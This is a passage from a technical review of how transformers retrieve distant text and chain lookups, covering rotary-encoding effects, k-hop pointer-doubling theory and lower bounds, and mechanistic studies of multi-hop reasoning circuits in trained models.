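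$$\sum_m \big[a_m \cos(\omega_m \Delta) + b_m \sin(\omega_m \Delta)\big]$$

Here $\omega_m$ is the speed of plane $m$, and $a_m$ and $b_m$ depend on the contents of the query and key. In Mistral-7B, the fastest plane makes a full turn in six tokens, and the slowest takes about five million.

At long distances, the fast planes have turned many times. Their contributions swing between positive and negative from one token to the next, so they no longer consistently support a match. The slow planes have barely turned and still reflect the contents. By Oskin's count, 39 of the 64 planes remain roughly aligned at 200 tokens, but only 15 at the edge of Mistral's 32,000-token window. In one document, the 15 slowest planes contributed 59% of the score between queries and distant keys, compared with the 23% expected if all planes counted equally.

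These planes are enough for an exact word match. Mistral-7B still retrieved every planted code after Oskin assigned all distant keys the same position. A match by meaning probably has a smaller advantage over other tokens, so it may fail without the fast planes.

Zhang and colleagues found some support for this explanation by changing token positions. Their method uses attention from selected heads to identify sentences relevant to the question. It then counts each irrelevant token as less than one position on the fast planes, which moves the relevant sentences closer to the question. This raised the NoLiMa score of Qwen2.5-7B from 28.5% to 46.1%, and the scores of the other three models by 9 to 17 percentage points. However, the method also squeezes irrelevant text together, which may make it less distracting, so the shorter distance may not explain the whole gain.

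Other results suggest that position is not the whole explanation. Modarressi and colleagues placed facts within the last 2,000 tokens and found that accuracy on two-hop questions still fell as the text grew longer. In a test of Mistral-7B, Oskin moved the planted passage from 32,000 tokens back to just over 8,000 tokens back. Retrieval by exact word rose from 20 to 24 out of 25, but retrieval by description stayed at 1 out of 25. Descriptions work best at distances well below 8,000 tokens, so the test does not rule out an effect of position.

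Longer texts also contain more tokens that compete for attention. As an illustration, suppose that the right token scores $d$ higher than each of $n$ others, regardless of distance. The softmax gives it a share of

$$\frac{e^d}{e^d + n}$$

If $d = 9$, as it might be for a match by meaning, the share is 89% among 1,000 tokens but 6% among 128,000. If $d = 14$, as it might be for an exact word, the share is still 90% among 128,000. A weak match can therefore fail in a long text where a strong one succeeds, even if position has no effect. But in Oskin's placement test, the description still failed when the model also had fewer competing tokens, so competition doesn't fully explain the failure either.

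### Failing to find a passage and failing to use it

A wrong answer does not show whether the model failed to find the passage or found it and failed to use it. Some errors have nothing to do with distance. GLM-5.2 got over a third of the two-hop questions wrong even in the shortest texts. It answered all the one-hop questions about the same facts correctly, so it could find those facts when the link was easy.

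Oskin's clearest evidence that the models fail to find the passage comes from asking them to name the described thing before giving the code. At the longest distances, this raised retrieval from 11% to 69% in Mistral-7B and from 16% to 75% in Llama-3.1-8B. When given the correct name, Llama retrieved the code in all 59 cases. The models could usually work out which word the description meant, and they could read the code once they had that word, but they usually failed to go directly from the description to the distant passage.

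Writing out intermediate steps may help other models in the same way. Banerjee and colleagues found that asking for brief reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points on two-hop questions but only 2 on one-hop questions.

A model can often easily recognise the link between a question and a passage when it compares them in isolation. Banerjee and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to rerank lines that an embedding search had retrieved. For one-hop questions, the model put the right line first at every length up to a million characters. The embedding search alone had to return up to 104 lines to include the right one.

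Some attention heads can also find such passages. In *HeadMem*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected heads that attend strongly to the answers to questions. Most of these heads match tokens. They used the selected heads to choose 2,048 tokens for the model to read again. On NoLiMa texts of 8,000 tokens, this method scored 24 percentage points higher than choosing passages by shared words. The heads compared queries and keys without rotary encoding, so distance could not weaken the match. But the result was not significantly better than letting the model read the whole text normally.

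A model can fail to use the right passage even when it is within range. In another of Oskin's tests, a search based on vectors from individual heads placed the described passage within Llama-3.1-8B's usable range in all 27 cases, so the vectors contained enough information to identify it. The model still never gave the right code.

Banerjee and colleagues separated the two failures by asking models to cite the lines that supported their answers. In one version, the text also stated the linking fact, such as what a dish contains. Nemotron cited the main fact only 12% of the time and answered correctly at the same rate, which suggests it failed to find the fact. GPT-4o cited the main fact 71% of the time but the linking fact only 21%. Citations are an imperfect measure because a model can use a line without citing it, or answer from what it learned in training.

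Similar passages can cause errors even when the right one is present. *UNREAL* (2026) added distractors to NoLiMa questions while always keeping the relevant passage. Distractors that a search had retrieved as relevant lowered scores more than random ones, and the gap widened as more distractors were added. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that accuracy falls in longer texts even when models retrieve all the evidence they need.

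## How many layers does a chain of lookups need?

A single induction lookup returns the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Some questions need several lookups in a row. Suppose a text says that the key is in the drawer, and elsewhere that the drawer is in the study. To work out which room the key is in, a reader has to look up the key, get "drawer", and then look up the drawer. A transformer can follow a chain of lookups with far fewer layers than one per link, because it runs lookups from all positions at the same time and can join their results.

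### The k-hop task

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, turned such chains into a formal task, the k-hop lookup. In a sequence $x_1, \dots, x_N$, one hop from position $i$ leads to the position just after the most recent earlier occurrence of the token at $i$:

$$\text{find}^1(i) = \max\{\, j \le i : x_{j-1} = x_i \,\}$$

Each hop after the first starts from the position the previous hop reached, so $\text{find}^k(i) = \text{find}^1(\text{find}^{k-1}(i))$. The model must output the token at $\text{find}^k(i)$ for every position $i$, or a special symbol if the chain ends early.

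A chain of lookups in the string "c d b c a b a" can start from the final "a", at position 7. The only earlier "a" is at position 5, so one hop leads to position 6, which holds "b". The previous "b" is at position 3, so two hops lead to position 4, which holds "c". The previous "c" is at position 1, so three hops lead to position 2, which holds "d". The chain ends there because there is no earlier "d".

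The hops always move left. The second hop starts at position 6 and has to look for a "b" before that position. If a head at position 7 searched for the most recent "b", it would find the one at position 6 and return the "a" after it. The model therefore has to track both the token each hop reaches and its position.

### One hop per layer

The obvious construction starts with the ordinary two-head circuit in the first two layers. At every position, the induction head finds the one-hop target and stores its position number as a pointer. Position 7 now holds a pointer to position 6, and position 6 holds one to position 4.

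Each additional layer follows one more pointer. In the third layer, position 7 attends to position 6 and copies that position's pointer, so position 7 then points to position 4. In the fourth layer, it attends to position 4 and copies that position's pointer, so it points to position 2. This way, a chain of $k$ hops takes $k + 1$ layers.

### Joining two pointers

The faster construction also uses the progress that other positions have made. These are the pointers for the example:

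| Position | Token | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | – | – | – |
| 2 | d | – | – | – |
| 3 | b | – | – | – |
| 4 | c | 2 (d) | – | – |
| 5 | a | – | – | – |
| 6 | b | 4 (c) | 2 (d) | – |
| 7 | a | 6 (b) | 4 (c) | 2 (d) |

In the third layer, every position attends to its one-hop target and reads the one-hop pointer there. This gives position 7 a two-hop pointer to position 4, and position 6 a two-hop pointer to position 2. In the fourth layer, every position can attend to its two-hop target and read the two-hop pointer there, which completes four hops.

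The example is too short for four hops, but adding "d e" at the front gives "d e c d b c a b a". The two-hop pointer from the final "a" leads to the second "c", and the two-hop pointer from that "c" leads to "e". Joining them, a technique called pointer doubling, takes the model from "a" to "e" in a single step. Each additional layer doubles the reach, so $L$ layers cover $2^{L-2}$ hops.

Sanford and colleagues state the result as a theorem. For any $k$, some transformer that reads from left to right computes the k-hop lookup with one head per layer, an embedding dimension that does not grow with $k$ or $N$, and this many layers:

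$$L = \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

Four hops take 4 layers, compared with 5 at one hop per layer. Sixteen hops take 6 layers instead of 17.

The formula agrees with the doubling argument when $k$ is a power of two. For other values, the printed proof seems to contain an indexing error. With $k = 3$, the formula gives three layers, but the proof's last step joins two one-hop pointers and so reaches only two hops. Reaching three hops by following a two-hop pointer and then a one-hop pointer takes a fourth layer. Rounding $\log_2 k$ up instead of down gives enough layers for every $k$, and the number of layers still grows logarithmically.

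The theorem assumes that the model stores each number with a precision proportional to $\log N$ bits. A pointer needs about that much space, since naming one of 100 positions takes 7 bits. The theorem also assumes that the model can apply any function to the vector at each position, and that the function can differ between positions. It therefore measures only how often positions must exchange information, not how hard it is to compute with that information.

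To follow a pointer, a head must attend to exactly one position. A simple way to do this is to represent position $j$ as a point on a circle, at the angle $2\pi j / N$. The dot product of a pointer to position $p$ with the key at position $j$ is then

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi (p - j)}{N}\right)$$

This equals 1 at the right position, but with $N = 100$ it is 0.998 at the positions on either side. The head has to multiply its scores by a few thousand before the softmax gives those neighbours almost no attention. Two dimensions are enough to store a pointer, but the weights must be very large.

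### Could fewer layers be enough?

Sanford and colleagues also argue that the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to $\log k$, unless the model is very wide. This lower bound depends on an unproven conjecture about massively parallel computation, a theoretical model of large computer clusters. Each machine can hold only a small part of the input. In every round, the machines compute separately and then exchange a limited number of messages. An attention layer is similar to one of these rounds, and Sanford and colleagues prove that a cluster can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its number of layers.

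The conjecture is that a cluster given a list of connections between $n$ nodes needs at least on the order of $\log n$ rounds to decide whether the connections form one ring or two rings of half the size. Computer scientists widely believe this but have not proved it.

The proof links the two problems by encoding each connection as a short string of tokens, so that two hops move from one node to the next. After $k$ hops, the chain has crossed $k/2$ connections. It is back where it started if there are two rings of $k/2$ nodes, and on the opposite side if there is one ring of $k$ nodes. A transformer that could do $k$ hops in too few layers would therefore let a cluster tell one ring from two faster than the conjecture allows. Because hops only move left, the input has to repeat the full list of connections $k/2$ times, so the result applies only when $k$ grows no faster than the square root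 of the input's length. It also requires the number of heads times the embedding dimension to grow more slowly than $k$.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a lower bound that doesn't depend on a conjecture, but for a different kind of chain. Their model has to apply $L$ functions in turn, and most steps also use information that appears only at the end of the input. Earlier positions can't see that information, so they can't prepare pointers in advance, as pointer doubling requires. A small transformer that reads from left to right can do the task with $L + 1$ layers but not with $L$. If every position can also attend to later ones, a number of layers proportional to $\log L$ is enough.

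The k-hop lookup is easy because the model can compute the next hop at every position from the text before it, without knowing where the chain will start. The theorem of Chen and colleagues barely constrains models at realistic sizes, though. It rules out an $L$-layer model only if the product of its heads, dimensions and bits of precision is at most $n^{2^{-4L}}$ for an input of $n$ tokens. With two layers the exponent is 1/256, so this bound reaches 2 only when the input has $2^{256}$ tokens.

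### Recurrent models and cheaper attention

A recurrent network reads a text once from left to right in each layer and carries a memory of fixed size. The hops run from right to left, so by the time the network learns where the chain starts, it has already passed the tokens it needs. It must either have kept them in memory or find them in the next layer's pass.

Sanford and colleagues turn this into a proof by dividing the text among $k$ players so that each hop leads to the part held by the previous player. The players speak in the order of the text, so the last player announces the first hop at the end of the first round, the previous player announces the second hop in the next round, and so on. Unless the messages are long, the players need $k$ rounds. A recurrent network must therefore have at least $k$ layers or a width that grows at least in proportion to $N/k^6$. The result also covers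 state-space models such as Mamba, which work like recurrent networks when they generate text. It does not depend on the ring conjecture.

The factor $k^6$ makes the bound less useful in practice as the number of hops $k$ grows. For 4 hops the factor is 4,096, so the bound can matter in texts of ordinary length. For 16 hops it is almost 17 million, and the bound gives little information about texts shorter than that.

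Similar bounds hold for some forms of attention that use less compute. Standard attention compares every query with every key, so its compute grows with the square of the text's length. Performer reduces this by approximating the attention matrix with a simpler one, and Longformer by letting most tokens attend only to a window around them. Neither can do $k$ hops in few layers without giving up most of the reduction. A one-layer transformer that writes out intermediate tokens also has to write at least $k$ of them or be very wide.

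Another method that reduces computation keeps the logarithmic depth. In *Fast attention mechanisms*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied approximate-nearest-neighbour attention, which sorts queries and keys into buckets so that similar vectors are likely to share one. Each query then averages only the values in its own buckets. They prove that a model with this attention can do $k$ hops with a number of layers proportional to $\log k$ and a width that grows more slowly than the length of the text.

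The proof relies on a special case in which a query attends only to keys identical to it, although the name suggests fuzzy matching. The experiments on induction covered only a single hop, in sequences of 100 tokens, so the proof has no experimental support yet for longer chains. In those experiments, Liu and colleagues trained a two-layer model with a form of ordinary attention and then switched it to the bucket method. The lowest error rate after the switch was 0.1.

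### How far can one layer go?

Adding heads to a single layer is a poor substitute for depth. In *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) proved that one attention layer with $k$ heads and no MLP cannot do $k + 1$ hops, however wide or precise it is. By contrast, the one-layer theorem for ordinary induction does not rule out success with a wide enough layer.

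The proof encodes a parity problem as a chain of lookups. The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. For two bits $x_0$ and $x_1$, the string is

$$a \;\; x_0 \;\; b \;\; (1 - x_0) \;\; ? \;\; s \;\; ?$$

where $s$ is "a" if $x_1 = 0$ and "b" if $x_1 = 1$. If both bits are 1, the string reads "a 1 b 0 ? b ?". The first hop leads from the final question mark to "b", and the second leads from "b" to 0, which is the parity of 1 and 1. The encoding works for all four combinations, and no token depends on more than one of the bits.

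Suppose that one head could do these two hops. Let $F(x_0, x_1)$ be the model's score for the answer 0 minus its score for the answer 1, multiplied by the denominator of the softmax. The denominator is positive, so it does not change which answer wins. A head's output adds up contributions from separate positions, so $F$ is a constant plus one term that depends on $x_0$ and another that depends on $x_1$. All of these cancel in the following sum:

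$$F(0,0) - F(0,1) - F(1,0) + F(1,1) = 0$$

The model gives the right answers only if $F(0,0)$ and $F(1,1)$ are at least zero and $F(0,1)$ and $F(1,0)$ are negative. The sum would then be positive, which is a contradiction.

With $k$ heads, clearing the denominators produces products of $k$ factors, and each factor depends on at most one bit. With $k + 1$ bits, each product is therefore independent of at least one bit, and the same cancellation occurs. So sixteen hops need at least 16 heads in a single layer. The true minimum may be much higher, because the number of heads in known one-layer constructions grows exponentially with the number of hops. The theorem does not cover models with an MLP after the attention layer.

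### Do transformers learn pointer doubling?

Sanford and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers with 2 to 6 layers on random sequences of 100 tokens. The sequences used an alphabet of four letters, and no letter appeared twice in a row. The first token gave the number of hops, from 0 to 16, and the model had to predict the answer at every later position. Each model trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 32 new sequences.

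The largest number of hops that the models handled well roughly doubled with every layer:

| Layers | Reach at one hop per layer | Reach with pointer doubling | Learned with small error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 5 | 16 | 16 |

The three-layer model's error stayed below 1% for one and two hops, then rose quickly. The two-layer model's error was at least 10% for anything beyond one hop. The five- and six-layer models handled far more than one hop per layer, so they must have learned some kind of shortcut.

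Their attention patterns suggest that the shortcut was pointer doubling. In the construction for 16 hops, the first layer attends to the previous token, and the next five attend to the targets 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 hops away. The trained six-layer model had heads whose attention best matched the same sequence of targets, except with 3 hops in place of 4. The four-layer model also followed the construction on four hops, with one-hop targets in its second and third layers and two-hop targets in its fourth. On 16 hops, the same model got 61% of the answers wrong, and its later layers showed no clear pattern.

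This evidence is observational, because the researchers did not ablate or patch any heads. The task was also easy in some respects. On average, a hop in these sequences moves only about three positions back, so 16 hops cover about half of the text. The embedding had 128 dimensions, more than the number of tokens, which may have let the models gather many tokens in one place instead of following pointers. Doubling the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding a layer, but it raised the four-layer model's parameter count from 0.8 to 3.2 million, whereas a fifth layer raised it only to 1.0 million.

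A model with enough layers for pointer doubling may still not learn it. When Sanford and colleagues limited the training data to 1,000 sequences, most models overfitted. The six-layer model still did fairly well on three hops, but its attention showed one-hop lookups in layers 4, 5 and 6, which is a slower construction than pointer doubling. With 3,000 sequences, the models did nearly as well as with unlimited data.

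A different training setup gave much worse results. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained four-layer transformers on sequences of 8 to 256 tokens, with one answer per sequence. The models learned one hop at every length, two hops only at length 8, and three hops at no length, although four layers are enough for four hops in principle. The largest training sets had 65,536 sequences, so a lack of sequences probably doesn't explain the difference. Sanford and colleagues' models were trained with an answer at every position and on short and long chains together, which may have helped them learn the first links. Altabaa and colleagues did not test this explanation for hops. On another task, checking whether a graph contains a given connection, their models succeeded only when training provided more answers per example.

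Models that reuse their layers may be well suited to such chains, because every step of pointer doubling is the same operation. A model could in principle run one layer repeatedly instead of learning a separate copy for each step. In *Reproducing Recurrent Transformers* (2026), looped models clearly outperformed shallow transformers on 32 hops in sequences of 256 tokens. The comparison used only one training run per model and did not examine how the looped models found the answers.

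Proofs that training finds a solution are rarer than proofs that one exists, but Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, give one for a related task. The model searches a network of one-way connections for a path and backtracks from dead ends. They prove that an idealised form of gradient descent teaches a two-layer transformer this search if the training examples are suitably chosen. They also construct deeper models that look ahead before choosing a branch. With $k \ge 3$ layers, these models can look $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead, because each extra layer doubles the distance beyond the first step, much as in pointer doubling. The training proof covers only the two-layer model, so it remains open whether training reliably produces the look-ahead.

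### What if the links were fuzzy?

Each link in a k-hop lookup matches two identical tokens. The theorems and experiments therefore show how exact matches can be chained, but not whether a model can chain lookups that match by meaning. They also don't directly cover the chains that researchers have found inside trained language models, where a single link may take several layers.

None of these studies measures how errors build up in a fuzzy chain, but a simple calculation gives a rough estimate. If each link is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of 4 links is right 81% of the time and a chain of 16 only 44%. Pointer doubling uses fewer layers but does not reduce this error, because a 16-hop pointer still depends on 16 one-hop links. A wrong link also affects every longer pointer that passes through it.

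Spreading attention over several positions can also produce a pointer to the wrong position. In "c d b c a b a", for example, the final "a" might partly match the first "c", so that position 7 gives 60% of its attention to position 6 and 40% to position 2. If the model stores positions as plain numbers, the pointer is $0.6 \times 6 + 0.4 \times 2 = 4.4$, and the next layer would attend to position 4, which neither match supports. With a 90% to 10% split, the pointer would be 5.6, and a sharp lookup in the next layer would still select position 6. A chain could therefore tolerate some fuzziness if each lookup clearly favours the correct position. If a lookup clearly favours the wrong one, later layers receive a pointer that they cannot distinguish from a correct one.

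## How do trained models carry out chains of lookups?

A transformer can in principle follow a long chain in few layers by joining pointers. Trained models often use slower methods, and the method depends partly on whether the links are in the prompt, the model's weights or text the model has written.

### Climbing a tree one layer at a time

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to find paths in trees with 16 nodes. The prompt lists the tree's edges, each as a parent followed by its child, then a goal and the root. The model must write the path from the root to the goal. A node can have two children, so the model must determine which branch leads to the goal before it writes the first step. Working upwards from the goal is easier because every node has only one parent.

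The model has six layers with one attention head each, and it reached 99.7% accuracy on new trees. Suppose the edges are "A B", "A C", "B D" and "B E", the root is A and the goal is E. The model then works as follows:

1. In the first layer, the head copies each parent into the position of its child, so the position of "E" in "B E" also holds B. The head also copies the goal, E, to the last position of the prompt.
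2. In the second layer, the head at the last position searches for E among the children and copies its parent, B.
3. In the third layer, the head searches for B among the children and copies its parent, A.

Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads in the second and third steps deduction heads. They reverse ordinary induction, completing A B … B with A. Because they copy the token before the match, the first layer's output enters their values instead of their keys. Each deduction head's output enters the query of the next.

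The first layer only prepares the edges, so a model with $L$ layers can climb at most $L-1$ edges this way, which is five in this model. The researchers tested this mechanism with causal scrubbing. If the head in layer 3 writes the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node there. Swapping head outputs between such trees preserved nearly all of the model's performance on paths of up to five edges.

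For longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores these partial paths at the positions of tokens it no longer needs, such as commas, which the researchers call register tokens. If the last position holds the path from G to B and a register token holds the path from B to A, the model can join the two. A linear classifier recovered the stored partial paths with an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Replacing the contents of the register tokens with those from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little effect on paths of five, and a large effect on longer ones.

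This resembles pointer doubling, although the researchers did not work out exactly how the model joins the paths. With full pointer doubling, six layers would cover 16 edges, enough for any tree with 16 nodes. The order of the prompt may be one obstacle. The analyzed lists run from the leaves to the root, so the edge above a node always comes later, where the node's own position cannot read it. Register tokens near the end of the list do not have this problem.

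When neither method reaches the root, the model guesses. Its last two heads raise the logits of the current node's children and lower those of leaves, so the model tends to choose a child that has children of its own. This guess is often correct on long paths, because a 16-node tree with a long path has few other branches. High accuracy on long paths therefore does not show that the model has followed the whole chain.

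Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, repeated the experiment after finding two problems with the original code. The code counted correct tokens instead of complete paths, and the trees it generated had a statistical bias that a model could exploit. After they fixed both problems, a model of the same size still reached 99.9% accuracy and used the same upward search.

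### Two links and some distractors

Llama-2-7B usually completes the two-link chain "Ann is the mother of Beth. Beth is the mother of Carol. Therefore, Ann is the grandmother of" with "Carol". In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that adding a second, unrelated family to the prompt halved the probability of the right answer. The model gave nearly equal probability to the final person in each chain.

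To study how a model learns to avoid this, Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with one head per layer on prompts with five shuffled chains. Each chain has two pairs, "A B" and "B C", and the prompt ends with the first item of one chain.

By about step 400, the model had learned to guess among the five chain ends. It attended equally to the second item of every pair, added these items up and subtracted the first items. B cancels out because it is second in one pair and first in the other, while C remains because it is only second. This rule separates the ends of chains from the middles but does not help choose between chains.

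After about 800 steps, accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The model had learned to look up one link per layer, which the researchers call the sequential query mechanism. The theoretical construction by Sanford and colleagues would instead join links, as in pointer doubling:

| Layer | One link at a time (learned) | Joining links (not learned) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The second item of each pair copies the first | The same |
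| 2 | The final A finds the first B and copies it | C finds the first B and copies A from it |
| 3 | The final A uses B to find C | The final A finds C directly, because C now holds A |

Joining links would save layers in longer chains, but both methods need three layers for a chain of two links. The task therefore did not favor joining links, whereas Sanford and colleagues had trained their models on chains of up to 16 hops.

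A simplified model helps to explain the sudden improvement. Let $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ be the attention that each layer pays to the right position, and let $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ be the strengths of the three matches, which training adjusts:

$$w_1 = S(\alpha, N), \quad w_2 = S(\beta w_1, 2N), \quad w_3 = S(\gamma w_1 w_2, 2N)$$

$$S(u, M) = \frac{e^u}{e^u + M}$$

Here $S$ is the share of attention that a position with score $u$ receives when $M$ other positions score zero, and $N$ is the length of the prompt. Each lookup depends on the earlier ones. With $N = 23$ and all three strengths at zero, $w_1$ is 0.042 and $w_2$ is 0.021. Raising $\gamma$ by 1 then increases the score in the third layer by less than 0.001, so training the last lookup achieves almost nothing until the others work. When Guo and colleagues trained only these three strengths, the loss stayed flat for about 1,000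 steps and then dropped suddenly, which shows that a stack of dependent lookups is enough to make learning abrupt.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 prompts, each with one distracting chain. It became accurate on prompts with up to four distracting chains, which fits a general lookup rule better than a rule for choosing between two chains. But they did not trace attention heads in Llama, so it is unclear whether the fine-tuned model looks up the links the same way the small one does.

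### How do heads in different layers fit together?

A later head can use an earlier head's output only if it reads from the directions in the residual stream that the earlier head writes to. Large models contain many previous-token heads and many induction heads. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) propose in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* that these heads share one set of directions, called a common bridge representation, rather than each pair having its own.

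They first watched such a channel form in a transformer with two layers and one head in each. They trained it to continue repeated segments of 10 to 19 random tokens, then tested it on longer segments with different token frequencies. To compare the two heads, they took the 10 strongest directions that the first head writes to and the 10 strongest that the second head's QK circuit reads from. If the columns of $V$ and $U$ hold these directions, the match between them is

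$$\text{sim} = \sigma_{\max}(U^T V)$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value. This equals the cosine of the smallest angle between the two sets of directions, so 1 means that they share at least one direction. The match rose sharply around step 2,000, just as the model began to succeed on the new kind of text. A one-layer model never learned the rule.

Song and colleagues then tested the proposal in pretrained language models, including GPT-2. The models had to continue a random segment that had already appeared twice. After filtering, the researchers had an average of nine previous-token heads and seven induction heads per model, and they made two kinds of changes:

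- **Swapping circuits.** Exchanging QK circuits among the induction heads reduced the probability of the right token only slightly, while replacing them with QK circuits from other heads reduced it a lot. The same was true of the OV circuits of previous-token heads.
- **Restricting what heads can read.** The researchers took the strongest directions that the induction heads' QK circuits read from, 50 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2. They then edited a quarter of all the model's heads. When these heads could use only those directions to decide where to attend, accuracy fell slightly. When the heads could use everything except those directions, it fell steeply.

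The steep fall after removing the directions is the weakest part of this evidence. The directions come from the induction heads, so removing them would damage those heads regardless of what the previous-token heads wrote. The swaps are more informative because they would fail if each pair of heads used its own separate channel.

These experiments explain how two heads combine into one lookup, but in a chain, the result of one lookup must also enter the query of the next. Retrieval heads in the three-stage symbolic circuit also seem to use earlier heads' output in their queries. Song and colleagues tested only what previous-token heads contribute to keys, so it remains open whether a shared channel also links one lookup to the next.

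### When the links are facts stored in the weights

Many questions need a chain of facts that the prompt does not contain. To name the capital of tennis player Rod Laver's home country, a model must recall that he is Australian and that Australia's capital is Canberra. Australia is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that connects the two facts.

On the usual account, the model works out the bridge entity in early layers and uses it to recall the second fact in later ones. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this order in an eight-layer transformer they trained on invented facts. The bridge entity was clearly present by layer 5, and the answer became more likely after that. They also replaced the layer-5 vector for a bridge entity with a vector for the same entity from a different fact. Late in training, the model still answered correctly,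 so the representation it used did not depend on which fact had led to the entity.

The model still failed whenever it had seen the second fact only on its own during training, never as the second step of a chain. Zhang and colleagues explain that the lower layers retrieve a fact learned on its own, and the upper layers only convert the result into an output. In a chain, the lower layers retrieve the first fact, so the upper layers would have to retrieve the second. The failures largely disappeared when the model used the same four layers twice, which made everything stored in them available for both steps. An induction head avoids this problem because it reads the link from the prompt, where heads in any later layer can find it.

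A model can answer a multi-step question correctly without following the chain. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) showed that even a one-layer model that spreads its attention evenly can answer two-step questions it has never seen, but only if its training data includes examples that repeat each bridge entity. The model learned to associate the subject directly with the answer, without using the bridge entity as an intermediate step. They also found signs of similar associations in fine-tuned large language models.

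The order of the steps is also less regular in longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied questions with two to four steps in GPT-J and Llama-3-8B. They inserted vectors from inside the model into a separate prompt and let the model describe them in words, which shows the earliest layer at which a vector reveals a given entity.

In Llama-3-8B, on two-step questions, the first bridge entity appeared at layer 4.6 on average, at the position of the subject, and the answer appeared at layer 10.1, at the end of the question. On four-step questions, the answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. The model therefore contained some information about the answer before the supposed first step was complete. In GPT-J, the answer still appeared later than the first bridge entity on average, but that comparison used only 42 four-step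 questions.

Liu and colleagues suggest that models may retrieve likely answers directly from the end of the question, and that later attention layers then select among them. When they disrupted early layers at the end of the question, GPT-J's predictions got considerably worse, but Llama's suffered much less. An entity can therefore be readable in a vector even if the model doesn't rely on it much, and the early appearance of the answer does not rule out step-by-step recall in Llama.

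Attention heads still have to carry the bridge entity to where the model produces the answer. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, looked for heads that do this in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They used questions in five languages whose individual facts the models knew. Their score favours heads that matter when the model has to work out the bridge entity, and penalises heads that also matter when the question supplies it:

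$$\text{score}(h) = z(I_{\text{first}}) + z(I_{\text{both}}) - z(I_{\text{second}})$$

Here $I$ is the head's estimated importance for questions about the first fact, both facts or the second fact, and $z$ puts these three values on a common scale. The researchers found 70 heads in Llama and 42 in Qwen that mattered in all five languages, out of 5,120 in each model. Ablating them raised the loss on the right answer by 1.7 to 2.1 nats in Llama and 0.8 to 1.2 in Qwen, while ablating random heads from the same layers raised it by at most 0.05.

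Kim and colleagues also doubled these heads' outputs on questions that a model had answered correctly in English but not in another language. This corrected 37% to 52% of Llama's errors and 12% to 35% of Qwen's, depending on the language. Doubling the outputs of random heads corrected about 10% and 5%, respectively. The heads clearly matter for these questions, but the evidence that they carry the bridge entity is less direct, because the researchers tested whether it was readable only for separate, language-specific groups of heads, and they read it from the whole layer rather than from the heads themselves.

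Bridge routing heads differ from chained induction heads because the model retrieves both facts from its weights, and attention moves the results between positions. Earlier research suggests that such facts are stored mainly in the MLPs. "Australia" does not appear in the question about Rod Laver, so an induction head would have no earlier occurrence to match and no following token to copy. The two kinds of chain are similar only in that a later component uses an earlier one's result.

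### Writing the steps down

A model can avoid a deep chain by writing out each intermediate result. The written token becomes part of the input, so the next step can start at the first layer. This is one reason chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in writing before it answers, helps with multi-step problems.

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, traced a circuit for this in transformers with two layers and one head in each. In one task, the model reads a string of bits and writes, after each bit, whether the number of 1s so far is odd (1) or even (0). For the input 1 0 1 1 0, it should write 1 1 0 1 1. Each new result $s_t$ depends only on the previous result and the next bit:

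$$s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The previous result is the last token the model wrote, but the model has to find the next bit. Suppose the five bits are followed by an end marker at position 6, and the model has written two results, at positions 7 and 8. In the first layer, attention finds the end marker and retrieves its position. The first MLP then computes $8 - 6 + 1 = 3$. In the second layer, the head attends to position 3, which holds the third bit. The second MLP combines this bit, 1, with the previous result, 1, and the model writes 0.

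Cabannes and colleagues call this an iteration head. Blocking all other attention left accuracy perfect, while blocking either of the two attention steps reduced it to near chance. The circuit also worked for other tasks. After training a model to copy bits, the researchers needed to retrain only the second MLP for the model to compute parity. Unlike an induction head, an iteration head looks up a position regardless of which token is there.

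Maltoni and Ferrara found a model that does use induction when it writes out a chain. The model receives five rules in random order, such as "C>D, A>B, B>C, E>F, D>E", and must determine whether F follows from A. It writes the rules in order, "A>B, B>C, C>D, D>E, E>F", and then 1 for yes or 0 for no. A model with two layers, one head per layer and no MLPs can do this. After the model has written "A>", the second head finds the earlier "A>" and copies B, as an ordinary induction head would. After the comma, the same head uses B to find the rule that starts with B. On average, more than 99% of the attention in each lookup went to the right token.

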